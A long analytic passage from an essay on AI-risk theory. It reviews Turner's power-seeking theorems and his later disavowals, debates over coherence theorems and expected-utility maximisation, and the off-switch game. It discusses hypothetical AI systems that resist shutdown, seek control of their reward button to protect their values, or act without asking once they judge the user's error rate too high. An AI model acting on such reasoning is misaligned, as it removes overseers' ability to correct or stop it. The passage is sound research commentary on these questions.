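The sixth version still required every state's reward to be drawn independently from the same distribution. In the seventh, from 2021, Turner and colleagues removed this condition, a mathematical advance that they highlighted in the abstract. They wrote that, for most prior beliefs about the agent's rewards, "one should expect optimal policies to seek power" if the environment has the right symmetries.

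The "most" is easy to misread because it still means most rearrangements, this time of a belief about which states have high rewards. A person's actual belief about a real machine isn't a random pick from those rearrangements.

The published paper's abstract is better. It says that in these environments "most reward functions make it optimal to seek power", which describes how many reward functions have this property without telling readers what to expect. Turner and colleagues also softened some of the smaller wording. In the seventh version, they worried that the theory might help someone build agents that "go on to disempower humanity", which became "disempower humans" in a later version.

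The caution about superintelligent agents stayed in the paper almost word for word. But the seventh version also states that the long-run agents of the main theorem "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". This statement is consistent with the caution because it is about optimal agents, but it is more quotable. None of the cautions addressed whether a trained agent's goal is the reward function its designers gave it.

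### The dispute of 2021

The forum critic who came up with the one-way street also advised people in 2021 not to cite the paper as one that "formally proves a core AI alignment argument". Turner replied that he either strongly disagreed with nearly every claim the critic had made or thought the critic was attacking things he hadn't said. He pointed to a note of caution in his latest post and to the paper's limitations section and conclusion.

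The critic had read the note and couldn't find a limitations section; Turner had meant a passage on future work. The critic had found the caution in the conclusion, but thought the title could still give the impression that the paper proved a core argument for existential risk from AI. An influential sceptic about AI risk had apparently already come away from an earlier version believing that it formalised the instrumental convergence thesis. Turner stressed that this was an earlier version, and said he had since discussed the newest results and their limits with that person.

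Turner said the critic's advice had been useful a year before, when the paper was very different. He still agreed with it, but no longer thought anyone needed to repeat it. He said he had put more care into hedging than he could recall seeing in most other work, and was "not interested in hedging any more" unless someone showed him a specific, blatant oversight.

In the paper, Turner and colleagues consider a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. They suggest that optimal policies "tend to avoid breaking the vase" because breaking it leaves fewer options. The critic also objected to this example, arguing that most reward functions are either indifferent to the vase or favour breaking it. For every reward function that favours an intact vase, swapping the rewards for "intact" and "broken" gives one that favours a broken vase. Turner conceded that he had "underspecified the scenario and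 claim" and said he should have claimed that most agents won't break the vase immediately. The critic didn't accept that either, and the exchange ended without agreement.

Both had a point. Suppose the robot's reward depends only on its final state, and it can stop anywhere in the room with the vase either intact or broken. Half of the possible final states have a broken vase, so for half of the reward functions, ignoring ties, the optimal robot eventually breaks it. But if the best final state has a broken vase, the robot can break it later, provided it will get another chance, whereas if the best final state has an intact vase, the robot must never break it. So waiting is optimal for every reward function, while breaking the vase now is optimal for only half. Turner's narrower claim is right in this case, but a reader of the paper would naturally take the sentence to mean that the vase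 survives.

The critic also pointed out that Pac-Man, Turner and colleagues' example of how widely the theorem applies, meets the theorem's conditions only if the ghosts move predictably. If even one ghost moves at random, the two sides of the choice no longer match. Pac-Man can still be sure of dying at once, but no policy can guarantee any other particular final screen, because the screen shows where the ghosts are.

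Turner conceded some of the criticism of the conditions. When the critic asked which condition the one-way street violated, Turner wrote out the general rule about forks that lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and agreed that its absence from the paper "needs to be fixed". He explained that he had concentrated on survival because death satisfies the rule automatically and he had limited page space. The critic had counted about 19 definitions, and Turner accepted that readers who didn't want to memorise the formal conditions deserved a cleaner explanation. He was less patient with the question of why environments that meet these conditions are worth studying, which he compared to being asked why he had bought a hammer that he used regularly and worked well.

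Turner was right that the paper contained prominent warnings, but they mostly concerned partial observability and the gap between optimal and learned policies. The critic was asking about the gap between the environments the theorem covers and those people care about. More warnings about observability or learned policies wouldn't have addressed that question.

### How introductions restated the result

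Most people who hear of a theorem never read its definitions, so they rely on summaries. One forum writer spent May studying Turner's research, including a draft of the paper Turner was then rewriting, and checked the main points with him in calls. The writer's summary, *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, restates the main theorem with unusual care: in an environment with the right symmetry, at least half of the rearrangements of a distribution over reward functions put at least half of the probability on functions whose optimal policy seeks power.

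The informal sentences around it are less precise. The writer explains the power of a state as how "many" reward functions have an optimal policy that passes through it. That is a different quantity from power, and the two can diverge widely. In Shah's story, trade school has more power, but most students should skip it. The writer also credits Turner with settling "whether competence necessarily involves power-seeking", but the theorem shows only a tendency, and it concerns optimal policies, which are far more than competent. The writer did plan to look next at goal-directed policies that are competent but not optimal. In a comment, Turner corrected a technical point about which reward distributions the theorems cover and admitted that the paper mentioned it only in a footnote, but he did not correct the description of power.

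A later online introduction to the theorems drew a better correction from a commenter, who objected that they prove less than a first reading suggests. The commenter said the theorems show that an agent picked at random from all the possible settings will probably seek power, but not that any particular agent someone trains probably will. The introduction's writer agreed that this was true of Turner's own papers, and the commenter offered to add a short caveat to the introduction.

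### When reward is not the goal

In 2022 Turner came to think that all the earlier cautions had missed the main problem. The theorems describe what is optimal for a reward function, and he and his readers had assumed this was informative about a machine trained with that function. In an essay that year, he argued that it usually isn't.

His argument concerns reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and error. The system acts, a person or a program gives the result a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with good scores become more likely. Textbooks say that the point is to maximise reward, so it is easy to assume that a trained system wants as much reward as it can get.

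Turner gives the example of a robot learning to put rubbish in a bin. A person presses a button whenever it succeeds, and each press strengthens whatever led to the success, such as a habit of grabbing rubbish when it comes into view. Later the robot works out that it could press the button itself. Doing so would strengthen the habit of pressing buttons, and the robot would gradually stop clearing up rubbish. If it has come to care about clearing up rubbish, that is a reason to leave the button alone. On this account, reward shapes an agent's goals during training, but those goals need not include reward.

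If that is right, we can't learn much about trained agents by counting reward functions. Avoiding shutdown might be optimal for most reward functions, but an agent trained on one of them wouldn't necessarily try to maximize it.

Turner had rejected an early form of this objection. Another researcher had told him that he shouldn't be thinking about optimal policies at all, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex and would take infinite computing power to find. Turner answered that researchers often train agents with algorithms "proven to eventually converge to the optimal policy". He was over-reading a theorem himself, since the proofs, as he admitted in a footnote, cover only algorithms that keep a separate table entry for every situation, which nobody uses for serious tasks. By 2022 he was explaining that such guarantees don't carry over to real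 machines, because they depend on the learner exploring thoroughly, and a machine that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself. He later added a note to the old exchange saying that he had been "very wrong to disagree" and that ignoring the advice had made his work much less useful.

He had made a better argument in that exchange, though. Nobody can predict how Garry Kasparov will open a game of chess, but we can safely predict that he won't let a weak player checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, if ordinary people can see that staying switched on serves a goal better, a clever machine with that goal should see it too. This argument requires a capable agent with a goal from any source, but not an optimal policy.

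There are several good replies to the 2022 essay, some of which Turner discussed himself. One is that training keeps whatever earns high reward, so it ought to favour agents that aim at reward. Turner answers that training just as strongly favours agents that aim at anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the target is always the only red object, training also selects for agents that go to red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly care about other things.

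That shows reward-seeking isn't inevitable. It is less reassuring about a system trained on many tasks, where the red objects and the rubbish vary from task to task and reward is one of the few things all the tasks share. Turner accepted that broad training might therefore strengthen thoughts about reward, although it would also strengthen the habits specific to each task. He thought the best remaining evidence for reward-seeking was that some people care a great deal about the brain's own reward signals, but he didn't think this made it the default outcome.

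Language models make the reply stronger. Early in training, the robot has no thoughts about reward for the button to strengthen, but a language model learns about rewards and training from text before anyone starts rewarding it. In 2025 Turner added a note to the essay saying that he hadn't understood this in 2022. He accepted that training a language model with human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts", and said the question was empirical. In 2023 he had already limited the essay's scope to training methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without having it plan ahead using a model of the world.

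A machine can want power without wanting reward. Turner's robot leaves the button alone because pressing it would change what the robot cares about, and Turner describes this as instrumental convergence. One of his collaborators remarked that such an AI would probably want control of the button, to stop anyone else from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. So the essay undermines the step from reward functions to trained agents, but it leaves the older, informal argument about agents with goals roughly as strong as it was, and if anything relies on that argument.

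### The disavowals

Turner applied the new argument to his own papers almost at once. When he announced the sequel with Tadepalli in 2022, he wrote that the original paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target, and that the sequel makes it less. He had been reluctant to share even the sequel, in case it encouraged worries he now considered subtly misguided. But he thought the sequel, unlike the original, had some chance of applying to realistic agents. He also added a footnote to the original warning against the mistake, and said this made the paper passable in that respect.

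On 16 May 2023 he put a note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still thought the post was beautiful and "correct in its narrow technical claims", but he called it "practically irrelevant to alignment". He said it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do, and he expected it to damage the intuitions of any researcher who hadn't first absorbed his argument about reward. He pointed readers to the sequel for a more realistic treatment.

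Ten months later he was harsher. In a memo published in March 2024, he attacked the argument that most of the possible AIs that do well in training secretly scheme against people, so training will probably produce one that does. In a footnote he described himself as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers on them, the original and the sequel he had been recommending.

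The memo borrows an example to show what is wrong with this kind of counting. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 of the 100 million possible problems in adding four-digit numbers. The network learned to add, even though almost every function that gets those 992 problems right gets most of the others wrong. Anyone relying on a count of functions would have predicted that it would fail on new problems. That prediction is wrong because the count weights all functions equally, while training strongly favours some over others.

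The same objection applies to counting reward functions. In the seventh version, Turner and colleagues wrote that "in the absence of prior information" one should expect a reward distribution to favour seeking power if the environment has the right symmetry. The addition example suggests that equal weights are a bad default even without prior information. Turner allowed that it might be better to count how many settings of a network's parameters produce each behaviour, and he cited some evidence for this. But those settings are much harder to count, and neither of his papers includes such a count.

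Looking back on his research in October 2024, Turner wrote that he felt conflicted. He was proud of the formalism and the 281 theorems in his thesis, but the papers treated reward as the agent's goal without saying so. He sometimes fantasised about retracting the original paper to stop it misleading people "into thinking optimal policies are practically relevant" to forecasting what training will produce. The paper has not been retracted or retitled, and the added footnote is the nearest thing to a formal correction.

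Turner still thinks the proofs are correct and the definition of power captures something real. He has said that we can learn something interesting from the theorems about agents that plan using their own goals, as distinct from optimal policies for a reward function. He also thinks people should keep testing AI systems for power-seeking and respond decisively if they see it. But he no longer infers a trained machine's likely behaviour from the count of reward functions, an inference that neither paper had proved.

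The forum post opens with the warning, but someone who follows a citation to the paper first sees the unchanged title. Later researchers have taken up his doubts unevenly. Krakovna and Kramar's 2023 extension starts from the goals an agent might have learned, which addresses part of the problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the original paper among related work on how advanced AI might seek power, and does not mention there that its lead author had disowned that use of it.

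## Do coherence theorems show that advanced AI will maximise expected utility?

Turner's doubts about reward don't affect an older argument. It starts from the supposed coherence theorem that any agent which isn't an expected utility maximiser will follow dominated strategies. According to the argument, a very capable machine would avoid such strategies, so it will act like an expected utility maximiser, which would usually find power useful. Writers cite real theorems for the first step, but none of them proves it.

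### Four axioms and a utility function

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern asked when we can describe someone's choices among gambles as maximising expected utility. They considered an agent's preferences over lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. They proved that a utility function represents those preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms:

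- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both are true, it is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z), for any Z and any p between 0 and 1.
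- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is good enough to beat Y, and another is bad enough to lose to it.

Suppose you prefer a holiday to a bicycle, and a bicycle to nothing. If the holiday has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, the bicycle's utility is the chance of a holiday that you would value exactly as much as the bicycle. If that chance is 60%, the bicycle's utility is 0.6. An even chance of a bicycle or a holiday then has an expected utility of 0.8, so you should value it the same as an 80% chance of the holiday.

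This construction uses every axiom. Continuity rules out cases where you prefer the bicycle to every gamble, or every gamble to the bicycle. Completeness means you can always compare the bicycle with a gamble, so there is an exact point where your preference switches. Independence lets us swap the bicycle for its equivalent gamble inside a larger gamble, and Transitivity lets us chain the comparisons together.

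This theorem implies that if no utility function fits an agent, the agent breaks at least one axiom. The theorem doesn't involve trading or exploitation, so it doesn't show that the agent will lose anything by breaking one.

### From a broken axiom to a loss

Other theorems on the usual list don't supply the missing step either. Leonard Savage's theorem has the same form as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, except that Savage derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. Dutch book results do involve a guaranteed loss. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely, and also thinks no rain is 60% likely, will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 60p for another that pays £1 if it doesn't. They spend £1.20 and get back £1. But these results constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

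The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that advanced AI will maximise expected utility. Suppose a walker with an umbrella gets a utility of 5 in rain and 3 in sun, a walker without one gets 0 and 4, and a walker with a leaky umbrella gets 4 and 2. The leaky umbrella is dominated, because the sound one is better in either weather. Taking the sound umbrella is best if the chance of rain is above one in six, and going without one is best if the chance is below that. In general, by the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible state a nonzero chance. But just as the example gave the walker utilities at the start, the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent must have them.

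The argument that breaking an axiom leads to a loss relies on a money pump, which is a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each improvement. If it starts with C, it pays to get B, then A, then C again, and ends up where it started but three pennies poorer.

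In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and concludes that rationality requires all three. For Continuity he finds only "almost a money-pump argument". An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid any chance of a particular disaster, however tiny the chance, which may be strange but does lower the agent's risk.

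Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume Completeness, so his case for those axioms depends on it. His conclusion is also about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI relies on a prediction of what machines will do.

### How the slogan spread

The claim that agents must maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation seems to have entered the AI literature through Steve Omohundro. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improving systems would converge on an architecture drawn from von Neumann's work on economics. In an appendix, he set out to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of the usual axioms.

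In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley found two main gaps in Omohundro's derivation. Omohundro shows that an agent without vulnerabilities has no cycles in its preferences, then treats those preferences as a complete ranking. But an agent can also avoid cycles by leaving some options unranked. Omohundro also overlooks Continuity. For choices under uncertainty, he relies on a simplified version of a 1987 argument whose author assumed every axiom except Independence and claimed to give only qualified support for Independence.

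A year later, Omohundro left out the derivation. In *The basic AI drives* (2008) and the accompanying talk, he presented the link with exploitation as the content of the economists' theorem. According to Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the theorem shows that any agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility: "Otherwise, it is vulnerable to being exploited." He also dropped the axioms at this step. The talk credits Robert Aumann, among others, with extending the theorem in the early 1960s. Aumann also published a paper in 1962 on how much of the theory holds without Completeness.

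Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most influential writers on AI risk, developed the argument in essays from about 2015. He appealed to a large family of coherence theorems instead of a single theorem, and wrote that they all point to the same structure. He suggested that if we can't describe an agent's behaviour with expected utilities, we should be able to find a dominated strategy somewhere in it.

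Thornley's appendix collects about two dozen passages like this. Omohundro's wording in the talk is as strong as Thornley says. One reader, explaining Yudkowsky's essay to others, wrote that any system either acts like an expected utility maximiser or throws away resources, which is the false claim without any conditions. Yudkowsky's own passages are more guarded. He told readers that his worked examples were not the real theorems, which he said were harder, and mentioned that one of the real ones needed some other assumptions. His summary was that if you aren't shooting yourself in the foot in sense X, you have coherence property Y. Each theorem fits this template with its own X and Y, but none of those he cited has "avoids dominated strategies" as its only X and "maximises expected utility" as its Y.

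Even Rohin Shah, the argument's best-known critic, began a sceptical 2018 essay by repeating the claim that anyone who deviates from expected utility theory "must be executing a dominated strategy".

### An egg, an album and a dollar

Thornley's counterexample depends on the difference between two ways of having no preference. Suppose you don't prefer either of two pots that each contain ten dollars. If someone adds a dollar to one pot, you will prefer that one, because you were indifferent and any small improvement to one option is enough to create a preference. Now suppose you don't prefer either a Fabergé egg or a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may still leave you with no preference. If so, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

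Even if you must choose something, your choice need not reveal a preference. You could pick the album on a whim and still not care about the dollar, whereas an indifferent person would care about it.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such gaps in 1997. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. You prefer A to A−, and have a gap between B and each of the other two. You start with A, and a trader offers you B in exchange. Since you don't prefer A to B, you might accept. The trader then offers A− for B, and since you don't prefer B to A−, you might accept that too. You now have the egg without the dollar, though you could have kept both by refusing to trade.

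You might do this, but your preferences don't force you to. Thornley suggests never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Once you have given up the egg with the dollar, you won't accept the egg without it, so you keep the album. You lose nothing by following this rule, because you didn't prefer the plain egg to the album.

The rule never makes you act against your preferences, provided that your strict preferences are transitive, you know which trades are coming, and you can work backwards from them. Suppose you turned down A earlier and now have to choose between two options. A conflict would arise if the rule forbade one option because it is worse than A, leaving you with the other, which you like even less. But by transitivity both options would be worse than A, so if you had seen this choice coming, you would have taken A in the first place.

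The last two conditions are demanding, and Thornley has since become less sure that we should assume machines will know in advance which trades they will be offered. He argues that when an agent does badly because it didn't foresee a trade, the cause is ignorance, not a defect in its preferences. An agent with complete preferences can also make bad trades out of ignorance.

### Yudkowsky, Gustafsson and Shah reply

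Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem. He wrote that if you can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and he didn't expect you to object. He said that this, added to the complete class theorem, gave a coherence theorem. But an agent following Thornley's rule would object to the second swap. Yudkowsky then asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, isn't an expected utility maximiser, and isn't dominated. Otherwise, he said, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which can't be exploited because it wants nothing. Thornley replied that a rock is a poor example because we can describe it as indifferent to everything, which would make its preferences complete. He instead offered any agent, however powerful, with the preferences in the egg example. Yudkowsky wanted to see what such an agent would do.

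Another commenter gave the more concrete example of an agent that prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if the first basket has at least as many of each fruit and more of one. Nobody in the discussion showed how to exploit this agent if it also follows Thornley's rule.

A harder objection involves chance. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you get the egg or the album, and a trader then offers to swap whichever you get for the other one plus a dollar. Because of the gap, you may refuse in both cases, which leaves you with an even chance of each. If you had planned to accept in both cases, you would have had the same chances plus a certain dollar. Thornley's rule allows both refusals, since in each case you don't prefer what you turned down to what you keep.

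Thornley answers such cases by saying that an agent that foresees the gambles can compare whole plans and reject any plan it likes less than another. This works here because accepting the trade never goes against your preferences. But you now make the same choices as someone who is indifferent between the egg and the album. One critic argued that an agent facing enough chance events would have to settle all its preferences in advance. Thornley disagrees, though he accepts that the rule fills in an agent's preferences as the agent turns options down. He thinks the agent would have to turn down a very wide range of options before it filled all the gaps in its preferences, which might never happen.

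In a comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, Gustafsson classed Thornley's rule as a form of resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even when your present options no longer give you a reason to. He said his book had already rebutted it. Once you hold the album, you can no longer get the egg with the dollar, so he saw no reason for that egg to stop you from taking the plain one. He added that wanting to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the rule, since you could also avoid them by having complete preferences. Thornley was willing to grant that you have no reason to refuse the plain egg. He needs only the claim that a capable machine might refuse it, and a machine that remembers its choices could easily work that way. This is enough to block the prediction that advanced AI will maximise expected utility, even if Gustafsson is right about rationality.

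Other readers thought the title was plainly wrong, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is obviously about coherence. One suggested "You don't need to maximise utility to avoid domination" instead. Shah offered a small theorem. Suppose there is always a definite amount that an agent would pay to move from one possible world to another, and nobody can money-pump it. If it would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, then you would have to pay it to go back from the third to the first. This is a real theorem about exploitation, but it only rules out cycles. Shah also pointed out that assuming a price for every move means assuming Completeness.

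Shah's main objection was that any English summary of a theorem leaves out some assumptions. He took the slogan to be short for a true claim: an agent with complete and transitive preferences is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. Thornley agrees that this claim is true, but objects to leaving out the assumption of complete and transitive preferences. Thornley has the stronger case, because although a summary can omit an assumption that every reader would grant, this one is a large part of what the argument sets out to prove.

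The title claims a little too much, though. We could turn Chang's pump into a theorem by assuming that the agent ignores options it has turned down and eventually accepts any trade it doesn't mind. The theorem would be correct, but we would then have to ask why a machine should satisfy those assumptions.

### Does everything maximise something?

Shah's 2018 essay argued that knowing a machine maximises expected utility tells us nothing about what it will do, because some utility function fits any behaviour. For example, a creature that only twitches on the ground perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever twitch it makes at each moment, given the whole history of the world so far, and 0 to anything else. Likewise, the agent that paid three pennies to end up with C might have wanted B at noon, A at one o'clock and C at two.

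This is consistent with Thornley's description of agents that no utility function fits, because Shah and Thornley apply utility to different things. Shah lets utility depend on the entire history, including the agent's own actions, while Thornley's example uses fixed preferences between an egg and an album. The argument about AI needs a utility function over things like money, territory or computing power, because without that restriction it doesn't imply that the machine is dangerous.

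Wentworth, who had reviewed Turner's post, made the restriction explicit in 2024. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, he complained of widespread confusion about what coherence theorems do and don't show, and started again from simple cases. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, published later that year, considers an agent that cares only about its final state in a deterministic Markov decision process.

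If a robot can go from any room to any other at each step but always stays where it is, its policy is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good. When it starts in the kitchen, it stays there though it could have gone to the living room, so for the policy to be optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the living room. When it starts in the living room, the same reasoning shows that the living room must be at least as good as the kitchen. This applies to every pair of rooms. Wentworth's theorem generalises the example. If contradictory choices like these link all the final states, the policy is optimal only when those states have equal value. Otherwise, the policy is optimal for some set of unequal values.

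Wentworth's result is a good answer to Shah's example of the twitching creature, provided the agent has distant goals. Every policy fits some set of rewards if we can choose a reward for each step, but many policies fit no interesting goal if only the final state counts. Wentworth also says the result extends easily to nearly optimal policies. He acknowledges that it is a toy result. The model has no uncertainty, and the proof fails completely if the agent doesn't know which state it is in.

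Wentworth's proof doesn't answer Thornley. It needs no trades or money pumps, which Wentworth considers an advantage, but this also means it doesn't show that an incoherent agent loses anything. A robot with a preferential gap between the kitchen and the living room might well stay wherever it started. No unequal values for the rooms would fit this policy, yet the robot would never end up anywhere it liked less than a room it could have reached. Wentworth would say that coherence concerns the preferences revealed by an agent's choices, whatever other preferences it has. That is a legitimate subject, but it leaves open whether a capable machine would have any reason to change.

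A reader of *A simple toy coherence theorem* raised a related doubt about whether building a superintelligence would produce a utility maximiser with goals about distant outcomes. The reader agreed that such a maximiser sounds dangerous, but thought people were switching between two claims: that we can represent a machine as maximising some utility function, which is hard to dispute, and that it is a maximiser internally, or relative to resources we care about, which nobody had argued for.

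### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes a weaker claim that doesn't need a coherence theorem of the kind Thornley denies. Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent for some creature, but argues that coherence is still relevant because it could make some behaviours much likelier than others without ruling any out.

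Grace's example is an assistant bot buying you a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. Then it accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. You are now paying $6 for less than you could have had for $5. An outsider could invent a goal that explains these choices, such as a love of saying yes to salespeople. But if the bot really wants you to have a good membership and keep your money, and it weights these aims differently in each comparison, then it has a reason to change by its own standards. Its makers also have a reason to fix it, and less wasteful bots may replace it. Grace expects such repairs to produce a less conflicted version of the same bot, one that pursues ordinary things like money and gym access more effectively, rather than an agent that wants one exact sequence of twitches.

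This is plausible, and it survives Shah's objection. But the force towards goal-directedness could be weak. Grace notes that humans have remained stubbornly incoherent, and concludes only that advanced AI has an incentive to become goal-directed, not that it will. Her argument also relies on incoherence being wasteful, and an agent that handles gaps in its preferences as Thornley suggests needn't waste anything.

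Coherence also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to work out a consistent value for everything. The agent may never meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies, and anyone who wanted to exploit it could use lies or threats instead, which also work on expected utility maximisers. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one.

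### Agents with incomplete preferences

One of Thornley's commenters objected that nobody had described a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem very dumb. Others suggested candidates, such as a system that leaves some comparisons unsettled because working them out would take too many resources, or one that copies people with gaps in their own preferences. Someone else thought only an agent "much bigger than the universe they live in" could have complete preferences.

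The traditional small improvement argument takes cases like the egg and the album as evidence that preferences can be incomplete. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) analyse this argument and two similar ones, and derive the exact rationality conditions under which they reveal incompleteness. They find that such cases need not cause any problem for rational choice, and suggest that a problem may arise only if the preferences are complete. If your preferences are complete, then not preferring either the egg or the album means being indifferent between them, with or without the dollar. By Transitivity, you should then be indifferent to the dollar as well, and you aren't.

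Thornley thinks training agents to have gaps in their preferences is a promising way to keep them from resisting shutdown. An agent with a gap between being switched off now and being switched off later would have no reason to give up even a little to change which one happened, just as a dollar doesn't settle the choice between the egg and the album. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would reliably let people switch it off. Thornley says they considered only agents with complete preferences because coherence arguments had led them to think they had to. If he is right, the slogan led researchers away from a possible solution.

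He also cautions that machines trained in the standard way might turn out to be expected utility maximisers for other reasons, and that machines that aren't maximisers could still be dangerous.

### Why it took so long to check

More than fifteen years passed between Omohundro's 2007 paper and Thornley's post. Nobody seems to have studied why the claim went largely unchallenged for so long, so most of the evidence comes from what people said after the post appeared.

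Authors were often vague about which theorems they meant, so the claim was hard to look up. A reader who tried might have stopped at the complete class theorem, which does involve dominated strategies, without noticing its assumptions.

Shah told Thornley that he had made essentially the same point in 2018, when he wrote that no coherence argument requires an agent to have preferences. He had deliberately used plain English and left out the axioms. That may have been the clearest way to argue against the conclusion, but it did not correct the description of the theorems.

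Some people had already seen the counterexample. An earlier essay by Wentworth discussed agents with incomplete preferences, using markets as an example. One of the strongest objectors to Thornley's title remembered liking that essay and using it in other situations, which they "somewhat embarrassingly failed to connect" to this argument.

The tone of the original essays may have discouraged readers from checking their claims. Yudkowsky wrote that people who looked up a theorem and doubted its relevance were making a kind of mistake he couldn't remember coming close to making. He also said that understanding utility took homework exercises he didn't know how to set. One commenter said that if Thornley was right, it was informative that someone could write so confidently and still be wrong. These remarks don't show that the tone actually put anyone off checking.

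Another commenter suggested that people had been looking for a different result, one showing whether the AI systems that succeed will tend to seek power. The theorems they found connect rational preferences with utility functions, and the commenter thought some people in the field had treated them as if they answered the question about success.

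## What does the off-switch game prove, and how did popular books present it?

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a robot that has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because it aims only at what its user wants and isn't sure what that is. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the paper's four authors, later built a popular book around the idea and used the phrase "provably beneficial" for the kind of AI he hoped it would lead to. People who read too much into this result come away too reassured, rather than too alarmed as with the power-seeking theorems.

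### Act, stop or ask

The robot has a plan worth u to the user. The user knows u, but the robot can only assign probabilities to its possible values. The robot can carry out the plan without permission, which is worth u, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by proposing the plan and waiting for the user to either let it go ahead or switch it off, with the same payoffs.

Suppose u is +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 on average. A user who never misjudges u approves the plan when u is +2 and stops it when u is −2, so deferring to that user is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 on average, and the robot should defer.

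The general proof is nearly as short. A user who always judges correctly picks the better of u and 0, so deferring is worth the average of the larger value, E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is always at least u and at least 0, its average can't be lower than the value of acting or of switching off. It is higher than both if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad, so even a robot that is 99% sure of its plan gains a little by deferring.

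A robot that is certain of u gains nothing by deferring to the user. If it knows that u is +2, acting is worth 2. Deferring is also worth 2 if the user is sure to approve, but less if the user might refuse by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend giving machines "an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives". *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* draws a similar practical lesson, that developers shouldn't build AI on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

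Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer only if the user's decision depends on u. If a coin toss decided whether the robot went ahead, deferring would be worth half as much as acting, or 0.2 in the example. The robot must also aim at the user's utility, which the model assumes. A machine that aims to make as many paper clips as possible has no reason to ask its user, even if it is unsure what the user wants.

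### A user who makes mistakes

Now suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. The user approves the good plan with probability 1 − e, which contributes 1.2 × (1 − e), and approves the bad plan with probability e, which subtracts 0.8 × e. Deferring is therefore worth 1.2 − 2e. Acting is still worth 0.4, so the robot should act without asking once e exceeds 0.4.

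The error rate that the robot should tolerate falls below 40% as it becomes surer that it knows what the user wants. If the plan is good with probability 0.9, acting is worth 1.6 and deferring 1.8 − 2e, so the robot should bypass anyone who errs more than one time in ten. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, a robot that favours its plan should defer only if the user's error rate is lower than the probability that the plan is bad. If the robot is 99% sure of its plan, it should tolerate an error rate of only 1%.

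Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discussed this problem in the original paper. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which had better not show its passenger a big red off switch. To see how uncertainty and human error trade off, they assumed that the robot's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². They then derived how much the robot gains by deferring instead of taking its next best option:

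gain = σ² × (average responsiveness of the user's approval to u) − |μ| × (chance that the user overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is larger when the robot is unsure and the user's approval depends strongly on the plan's true value. The second is the robot's expected loss if the user overruled it at random. In the paper's main examples, the user's mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, which is a more favorable assumption about the user than one would expect from the toddler case.

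Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. The same paper shows that a robot less certain than its evidence warrants is less valuable to its user, and that insisting on a strong incentive to defer reduces the robot's value more when it has more options.

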